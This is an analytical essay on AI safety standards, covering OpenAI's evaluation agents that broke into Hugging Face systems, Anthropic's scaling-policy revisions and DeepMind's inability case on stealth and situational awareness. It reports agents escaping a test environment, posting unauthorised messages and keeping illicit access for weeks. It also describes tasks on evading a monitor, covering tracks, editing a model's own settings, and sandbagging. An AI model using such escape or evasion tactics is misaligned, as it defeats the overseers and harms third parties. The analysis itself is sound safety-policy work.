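It would have been better to ask what would happen if the containment failed. Sizewell B had a second protection system because the inspectors did not completely trust the first. OpenAI also had a second system, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations, which tested the hacking ability of models that had fewer safeguards than usual.

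OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but replaying the incident somewhat favors these monitors, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve them. The replay doesn't show how the older monitors would have performed, or how well the current ones will catch a different kind of misconduct.

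Another gap resembles the one in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI built a test only after the break-in to measure how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. The models were therefore far more dangerous inside the company than the public product would suggest. The model that led the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an assessment tied to release would not have covered it.

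It matters that both gaps could have been filled. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If an assessor had demanded proof that the models would never try to escape, nobody could have supplied it, and the evaluations might have stopped indefinitely. Asking OpenAI to switch on its own monitors would have delayed the evaluations much less.

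By 5 July there had been an incident, so the case for stopping did not depend on missing evidence. A team inside the company had seen the forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They closed a known route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, says in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the company simply patched the immediate flaws and carried on.

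British nuclear inspectors expect more than that. Their rule for faulty reactor software also requires the operator to look for similar errors elsewhere. Applying that rule on 5 July would have kept the evaluations off until someone had explained what the agents were doing. The break-in only partly supports an assurance-based standard, because an incident-based one would also have stopped the evaluations in time if the people who knew about the incident had told the people who were deciding.

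### What the developers changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs.

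OpenAI paused development partly because of the break-in and partly because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's own policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that it had never before paused development over safety. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have paused without Astra, or for how long.

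The new monitoring rule is a clearer response to the incident. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened on 5 July. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Staff who fall behind schedule will have a reason to dismiss alerts quickly, so it would help to know how often they do.

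Anthropic also found that its models had reached real systems without permission during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since built a detector for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Cotra notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, reported slowing some training to improve safety.

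### Learning by gradual release

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argues that tests won't catch everything and that, for subtle problems, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". The company expects its tests to lag behind practice sometimes and promises to fix problems quickly when that happens. For the severe risks it already knows about, it relies on extensive testing before launch.

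The argument is fairly strong. Nobody can write a test for a problem nobody has imagined, and OpenAI says it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. But learning this way is safe only if someone notices the harm, it stays small until then, and it can be undone. Waymo's surface-street driving meets these conditions fairly well, since most of its collisions are minor and the company must report its crashes.

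The GPT-4o update met these conditions less well than its quick withdrawal suggests. The A/B test limited the harm because few people had the new version, but it measured whether users were pleased and so did not detect the problem. OpenAI saw the problem only after releasing the update to everyone. A gradual release limits harm only if the early stage can detect the failure. The company could restore the old model in a day, but a user who had acted on bad advice that weekend might not have been able to undo the consequences.

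A developer can take a long time to notice a failure, even in its own systems. In the Hugging Face case, the agents left their first message on 12 May, and a team saw some of their activity later that month. But OpenAI began to uncover the full extent of the activity only after the alert on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message.

Once a model is in public use, noticing a failure could take even longer. If an agent working for a user sends the police a false tip about a real person, the police may not know that an AI wrote it, and the developer may hear nothing unless someone traces the tip. A credible tip could do serious damage within two months. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a developer that takes two months to learn of a failure will be close to replacing the faulty version by then.

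A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when some failures go unnoticed. Let p be the chance that a model does something harmful in one use, and d the chance that someone notices and reports it. The chance of no reports in n uses is then (1 − pd)^n. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on pd, so the upper limit on p is about 3/(nd).

| Share of failures that someone reports | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a million uses with no reports |
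|---|---|
| All | 1 in 333,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,300 |

For AI agents, nobody knows d. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that many incidents may never become public. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that investigators later found unauthorised agent messages on more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish as much detail about the break-in as it did, so what the public knows depends heavily on the company's cooperation.

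This is a serious flaw in any incident-based standard for AI. A developer with poor monitoring will have fewer known incidents than a careful one, so it will look safer. Anthropic found its own security-test incidents by going back through more than 141,000 records, and a company that had never looked could have claimed a clean record. To support such a claim, a developer could measure d directly by staging harmless failures without warning its monitoring staff and counting how many they catch. This is the same idea as Kaur's positive control. If they caught 45 out of 50, a clean record would be some evidence of safety, at least for failures that resemble the staged ones.

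## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's rule for risks it cannot exclude

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update although nobody had tested it for sycophancy. Anthropic treated a gap in its evidence very differently when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help amateurs build a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out either, so it applied the safeguards that its policy required for models with that ability.

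No frontier developer has counted missing evidence against its own product more clearly than Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic replaced the rule behind that decision nine months later, in February 2026, mainly because the company was no longer willing to commit to a standard that its competitors might ignore.

### How the rule worked

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2023. The policy lists capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, the baseline.

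The threshold at issue in May 2025 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to decide about each model in five steps:

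1. Check whether the model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. It counts as such if its test results match those expected from at least four times as much effective computing power in training, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have built up.
2. If so, test it fully. Staff must identify the likeliest routes to harm, look for strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring those skills out, using versions of the model without safety training.
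3. Decide whether the evidence shows that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision.
4. If the evidence doesn't show this, act "as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. The company then applies the ASL-3 safeguards and checks that the model doesn't need ASL-4.
5. If the ASL-3 safeguards aren't ready, use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If that is impossible, withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete its weights.

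The fourth step put the burden of proof on Anthropic. In a footnote to the policy, the company anticipated a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

The third step was weaker because two of the company's own leaders judged whether its evidence was good enough. If they decided to proceed, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. But the policy gave no outsider the power to overrule them.

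Anthropic could still release a model that failed the test, as long as it added the safeguards. This is often better than refusing to release it. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model is worth $1 billion, and that a model over the threshold would cause $10 billion of harm on average without extra safeguards. Safeguards costing $50 million would prevent 80% of that harm. Releasing the model with safeguards is then the best option if the chance that it is over the threshold is between about 0.6% and 48%. Below that range, the safeguards cost more than the harm they would prevent on average, and above it, refusing to release the model is better.

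The range shrinks as the potential harm grows. If the harm were 100 times as great, refusing would become the better choice once the chance reached about 0.5%. A rule that works well for one threshold may therefore be too lenient for another.

### What the tests found

Anthropic had anticipated the problem. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below CBRN-3 to stay under ASL-2, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

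Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several of these tasks. It was stronger on tests about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers, and was better at using tools. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic launched on the same day, showed more modest gains that did not approach the threshold, so it stayed under ASL-2. The rule therefore did not move every new model to the higher level.

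The models' system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only average. Anthropic considered this increase close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

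A high score on a written plan doesn't show that the person could carry it out, because laboratory work needs practical skill and a process with many steps can fail at any of them. A low score would have been reassuring, because someone who can't write a workable plan even with the model's help is unlikely to succeed in the laboratory. The test was therefore better at showing that a model was safe than that it was dangerous.

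Anthropic wrote that such tests are inherently difficult and take longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic was still studying Claude Opus 4 when it released the model. In its shorter announcement, it added that it might remove or adjust the new protections if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Under an incident-based standard, the company could have released the model with the old safeguards and finished the study afterwards.

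### The safeguards

Most of the new protection against misuse came from classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that reliably get past a model's defences. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Experts had told Anthropic that most of the danger lay in help with long processes, for which an attacker would need to get past the defences repeatedly.

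Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a plan to fix weaknesses within days or weeks. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. At one megabyte a second, for example, transferring a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

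Anthropic also needed evidence that these safeguards worked, but the standard for it was looser. The policy required tests showing that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but it did not set a number of testing hours or a pass mark. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it then fixed. It believed that the protections met its standard, but acknowledged that they would almost certainly not be perfect. Still, showing that safeguards work is easier than showing that a model is harmless, because testers can attack a classifier thousands of times and count how often it fails.

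Starting early also let Anthropic avoid a delay, because the safeguards were ready by the time it found that it could not clear the model. If it had started work on them only after the tests, the fifth step would have required it to either improvise measures or withdraw its best product.

### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat. OpenAI stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it rated the agent High as a precaution and activated the corresponding safeguards.

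Within about two months, two competitors had responded to the same doubt by applying safeguards, which suggests that such a rule is practical. But both companies had safeguards ready and could still sell the product. Neither case shows what a developer will do if the only adequate response to its uncertainty is not to release the model.

### Changes before the release

Anthropic had revised the policy twice in the two months before it released Claude Opus 4. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below, arguing that thresholds don't fall neatly into groups. When Claude Opus 4 was released, the company had still not specified the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons. It would have had no finished list of safeguards to apply if it had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, the next threshold, which concerns help to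 state weapons programmes.

The second change took effect on 14 May, about a week before the release. ASL-3 security was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, and until then the only insiders it did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic extended this exception to all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

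Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a company should not lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. Anthropic reasonably argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft by one of a few employees. Greenblatt's objection is still a good one, because the rule's only consequence for missing evidence was a duty to add safeguards, and Anthropic could decide how strong those safeguards had to be.

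### From a duty to a recommendation

The rule became harder to apply with another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The company therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

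Under version 2.2, a model over this threshold needed ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Anthropic already had the security, and the sabotage report provided much of the affirmative case. The company therefore did roughly what the rule would have required if the company had admitted that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

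Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the basic design of version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the current version on 2 December.

The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are still assurance-based. For each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. But Anthropic no longer commits to meeting them on its own. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

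| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below a threshold | It treats the model as over the threshold | It gives its view of whether the model is over the threshold in a risk report |
| Anthropic cannot meet the standard for a model over the threshold | It uses interim measures, or withdraws the model | It promises to delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
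| The model might help amateurs to make chemical or biological weapons | It applies ASL-3 | It keeps the ASL-3 protections or improves them |

The last row is an important point in Anthropic's favour. The company now plans to keep the protections it introduced as a precaution in 2025, regardless of what its competitors do. It also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover.

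The burden of proof has nevertheless moved. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could largely automate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors can argue convincingly that their models are safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and must then use its best judgement. In 2025, Anthropic had to act because it lacked evidence about its own model, but now it may not have to delay if it lacks evidence about other companies.

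The same shift affects outside review. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, but not if Anthropic merely cannot rule this out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review.

In November 2026 Anthropic did act before it had direct evidence. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing in which the company determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the 2025 rule, that uncertainty would probably have been enough by itself. It helps that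 the current definition lets the company count expected progress, but the company must still conclude that it has met the threshold before the rule applies.

### Credit for promises

Outside assessors disagree about how much a written commitment is worth. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. They welcome the new reports but note that these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

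In December 2025, two months before the rewrite, Stelling, Murray and colleagues had graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies lost marks because they had not put a number on the risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

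These ratings count a missing commitment as a failing, much as an assurance-based standard does with missing evidence. This is sensible, since a company that has never named a stopping point can always find a reason to continue. But a grader who reads only the framework may give more credit to a promise the company will later abandon than to an honest admission that it won't stop unless others do. To correct for this, a rating would also have to record whether companies kept their commitments, and whether they withdrew any as the time to keep them approached.

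### Greenblatt's case against expecting a pause

In early 2025, before Claude Opus 4 existed, Greenblatt argued that nobody should expect AI companies to stop because they lack a safety case. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of being able to produce "high-assurance" safety cases for AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, if they built it within four years. Such a case might have to show that the company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25%.

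Part of his reasoning was that a company would probably have to stop the world's most capable states from stealing its models, even in their most determined operations, and he doubted that any company could do so in four years.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which an AI secretly works towards its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance that the model's design, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and tests of behaviour will all point away from scheming. Even if they did, he would only lower his estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would require a further reduction by a factor of about 12 (he writes 13).

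A company might do this by showing that its monitoring and restrictions would stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction this way is infeasible without an excessive burden, and about a 40% chance that a tenfold one is. A fourfold reduction would lower 3% to about 0.8%, and a tenfold one would lower it to about 0.3%. Neither meets the target, so the company would need more evidence from elsewhere.

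Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, AI might speed up the safety research enough to add the equivalent of six years of work. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to sabotage the research, so the company would first need a safety case for them.

He also points out that an 80% chance of being safe is much easier to achieve than strong confidence in safety in 80% of the possible outcomes. Most of the systems that fail his standard might therefore be harmless, but the company couldn't tell which ones.

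The 3% figure is a personal judgement. Greenblatt acknowledges that such estimates depend heavily on prior beliefs, and someone who started out much less worried about scheming could reach 0.25% from the same evidence. But that doesn't make the safety case adequate, because a sceptical regulator has little reason to adopt the company's starting estimate.

Greenblatt expected companies to continue without the missing evidence. Producing it would probably require a pause of many years, and a company that paused alone would no longer be competitive. He thought most companies would continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, though some might stop if they thought the risk was above 50%.

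More controversially, he argued that a company notably more responsible than its rivals should not pause alone in many such situations, because by staying at the front it can use its powerful models to reduce the danger from other developers' models. He made an exception for a pause that governments or a strong agreement imposed on all the main developers.

### Whether a careful company should stop alone

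The competition argument holds only if a careful company reduces its rivals' risk enough to offset its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the rivals would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company dropped out. If the company continues, it adds a 2% risk of its own, but its research and example cut the rivals' risk to 7%. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 8.9%, so the company should continue. If the rivals' risk falls only to 9%, the total is about 10.8%, and the company should stop. With these numbers, the company has to lower its rivals' risk by at least about 1.8 percentage points to justify its own.

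Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be negative. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it induces others to race too. In the example, if Anthropic's presence raised the rivals' risk to 11%, the total risk would be nearly 13%. A company that can't show its model is safe would then be relying on a second, self-flattering claim that it can't show either. Greenblatt himself expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way.

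Version 3.4 partly addresses the problem. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with other developers to justify going ahead, it must publish its analysis of the competition, and the board and the trust must approve the report. These requirements are better than leaving the claim unstated, but the people who check it still belong to the company or its oversight body.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends staying in the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He writes that he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is a plausible account of how good practices spread, though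 Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it. He also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this concession because it weakens the case for staying in front.

Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That approach would require evidence of danger to justify stopping, whereas the 2025 rule required evidence of safety.

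Other critics no longer accept this position. In November 2026 The Next Web reported on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement is a strong reply to the idea that a company can drop such a commitment and keep the trust the commitment earned, though it doesn't settle whether a unilateral pause would reduce the total risk.

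Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had in fact slowed down alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

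These steps are evidence against the view that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The steps also show that opinion has moved since early 2025, when Greenblatt observed that few companies had publicly accepted that slowing down might ever be right. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown.

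But Greenblatt predicted short delays. He thought companies would not stop for years even if they could not make a safety case, and a six-week delay doesn't test that. Anthropic has not said what evidence would end the delay or what finding would extend it, so an outsider can't tell whether the company resumed training because it had answered its doubts or because it could not wait any longer.

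## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Greenblatt doubted that any company could soon make a strong safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts, partly because such a system might be scheming. Developers of a weaker model can make an easier argument, that the model would not be good enough at scheming to cause severe harm even if it tried. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*.

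Phuong and colleagues were probably right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was bad at most of the relevant tasks. But their safety case also relies on claims they gave little evidence for, such as that ordinary workplace supervision prevents severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 doubts about the case, ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already raised.

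### The argument

Inability arguments for AI go back to two papers from 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues then sketched an example safety case based on inability. Feakins and colleagues trace much of the later work, including templates from the UK's AI Security Institute, to these two papers.

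Phuong and colleagues applied the argument to misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. They considered three ways a model working inside a company could cause severe harm: hiding flaws in code, distorting research, or steering people into bad decisions. They argued that to cause such harm, the model would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth (the ability to evade oversight) and have at least basic situational awareness (the ability to work out the details of its own setting and use them).

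If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, so the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. This argument is valid, but its premises are open to doubt.

| Claim | Evidence from Phuong and colleagues | Judgement of Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model needs basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | Two papers, cited as expert consensus | They show only that awareness matters for safety |
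| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | A short comparison with how companies have supervised staff | An intuitive analogy, with counterexamples |
| Companies will oversee AI at least as well as they oversee people | The same comparison | Not established |
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming takes | The design of five tasks | Moderate support |
| The model is worse than people at those tasks | Test scores | Moderate support |
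| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | The design of 11 tasks | Weak support |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Test scores | Moderate support |

Barrett and colleagues also object to the "either one" step, because a model with only one of the abilities might still cause harm. This is an objection to the claim that both abilities are necessary, because if they are, lacking either one is enough to rule out the harm.

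The risk estimate depends heavily on whether the model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor sees a 20% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough awareness. If the two are independent, there is a 4% chance that it has both. If there is also a 20% chance that stealth isn't needed, the chance that the model could cause severe harm rises to 7.2%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that stealth isn't needed, which no test of the model can settle.

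The 4% figure has the same weakness as the reliability claims for two computers at Darlington. If something makes both sets of tests misleading at once, the chance that the model has both abilities could be as high as 20%.

### The tests

The testers tell the model to be devious, so the tasks measure its ability to scheme rather than its inclination to do so. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of these tasks. In Strategic Rule Breaking, a stealth task, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible. It can go faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules without being caught. In Max Tokens, an awareness task, a settings file limits how much the model can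 write at a time. The task requires a longer answer, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own settings.

The case judges stealth by comparing the model's scores with those of people who tried the same tasks, and awareness by a set pass rate. Phuong and colleagues called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised taking the human scores "with a pinch of salt" because few people had tried the tasks and their results were noisy.

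Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each task. It never succeeded on eight of the 11 awareness tasks. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a task in which it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. It also did badly on three of the five stealth tasks. Its results on the other two were similar to people's. It succeeded about 44% of the time at sabotaging a decision and about 35% of the time on a task called Oversight Pattern.

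Fifty failures in a row put the success rate on a task below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. A model that could do the task 2% of the time would still have a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts. On a stealth task, a low success rate is reassuring even if it isn't zero, because each failed attempt gives someone a chance to catch the model. It is less reassuring on these eight tasks, which tested awareness, because a failed attempt by the model to learn about its surroundings may look like an ordinary mistake, and the model can try again.

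The 11 awareness tasks are also less varied than they sound. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them require the model to realise that it must edit a settings file, and estimated that there are about three truly different tests. A refusal test full of paraphrases has the same problem. Most of the tasks also fit in a single session, so they wouldn't show what a model with a memory could piece together over weeks.

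The reviewers thought two of the stealth tasks were good evidence. In Cover Your Tracks, the model has to hide what it has done, and in Classifier Evasion, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. Strategic Rule Breaking is weaker evidence, because a model might fail it through poor planning alone. For the model under test, poor planning is about as reassuring as poor stealth, but the next model could pass by planning better, even if it is no better at stealth.

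A model might also fail the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but according to Barrett and colleagues they took no measures against it. The problem is partly circular, because a model needs some situational awareness to know that it should fail a test of situational awareness. If a capable model would fail the tests half the time, for whatever reason, then by Kaur's likelihood ratio a failure can at most halve the odds that the model is capable.

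There are reasons to think Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were real. The model often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, and it sometimes struggled with long plans. An outside group that tested a later preview also judged that the model wasn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed.

### CrowdStrike as a defeater

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months together. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. The method is meant to establish enough confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

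A specific doubt of this kind is called a defeater. If it is left unresolved, one step of the argument fails, and so does everything that depends on that step. The people making the case can answer it with evidence or narrow their claim so that it no longer applies. They can also leave it unresolved, but then they have to assess the remaining risk and explain why they accept it.

One claim in the table is that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues need this claim because they compare AI with employees. If supervision stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, a model under similar supervision would have to be as stealthy as those saboteurs to cause severe harm.

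On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in Britain alone were $2 billion or more. This required no stealth, because one bad change got past the ordinary controls. The claim is therefore false as it stands, and without it there is no good reason to think a model needs top human-level stealth. A clumsy model might do the damage with a single change to widely used software, and people would notice too late to prevent it.

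Google DeepMind could answer this by limiting the claim to harm that takes a long campaign of sabotage, or by showing that no change the model makes can reach millions of computers before someone has tried it on a few. The published case does neither. This removes one of the reasons for believing that Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe, though it doesn't make the model dangerous.

The CrowdStrike example isn't a perfect match, because the bad update was an accident. Software companies release so many updates that it isn't surprising when a disastrous one occasionally gets through. A saboteur has to get a particular bad change through, which is harder. But the safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming, and a misaligned model could also cause an accident.

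The reviewers' other main example is weaker. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. That loss isn't severe by Barrett and colleagues' own definition, which requires a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

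### Undefined terms

The reviewers had to supply that definition because Phuong and colleagues gave none. Another Google DeepMind paper leaves it to society to set the exact threshold. That is reasonable, but nobody can check the claim until the threshold is set. If it were $100 million, Knight Capital would be a counterexample after all.

The case also doesn't describe the system it covers. It concerns "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. It doesn't specify which teams would use the model, what tools they would give it or who would check its work. Barrett and colleagues wrote their own description of the system, with 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its permissions, the monitors and the people who review its output. The tests cover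 only the language model.

The other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, an engineer might paste a description of the company's network into a prompt, giving the model information it could never have worked out. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher runs an agent in a badly isolated test environment, with a privileged account and open access to the internet. The agent needs hacking skill and the ability to plan, while stealth and situational awareness are helpful but not required.

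The Hugging Face break-in came three months after the review. The harm was far from severe in the reviewers' sense, but the break-in is strong evidence against the claim that companies will oversee AI at least as well as they oversee people. An OpenAI team had seen the agents bypassing security, but the agents kept their access for another six weeks. An employee seen doing the same would probably have lost access sooner.

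It is also unclear what decision the case was meant to support. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments. Phuong and colleagues published their paper in May. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or regarded it as research.

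In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds for misalignment were "intended for illustration only", and the company had not tied them to any rule for accepting risk. The policy therefore stated no consequence for a model that crossed a threshold by passing the stealth and awareness tests.

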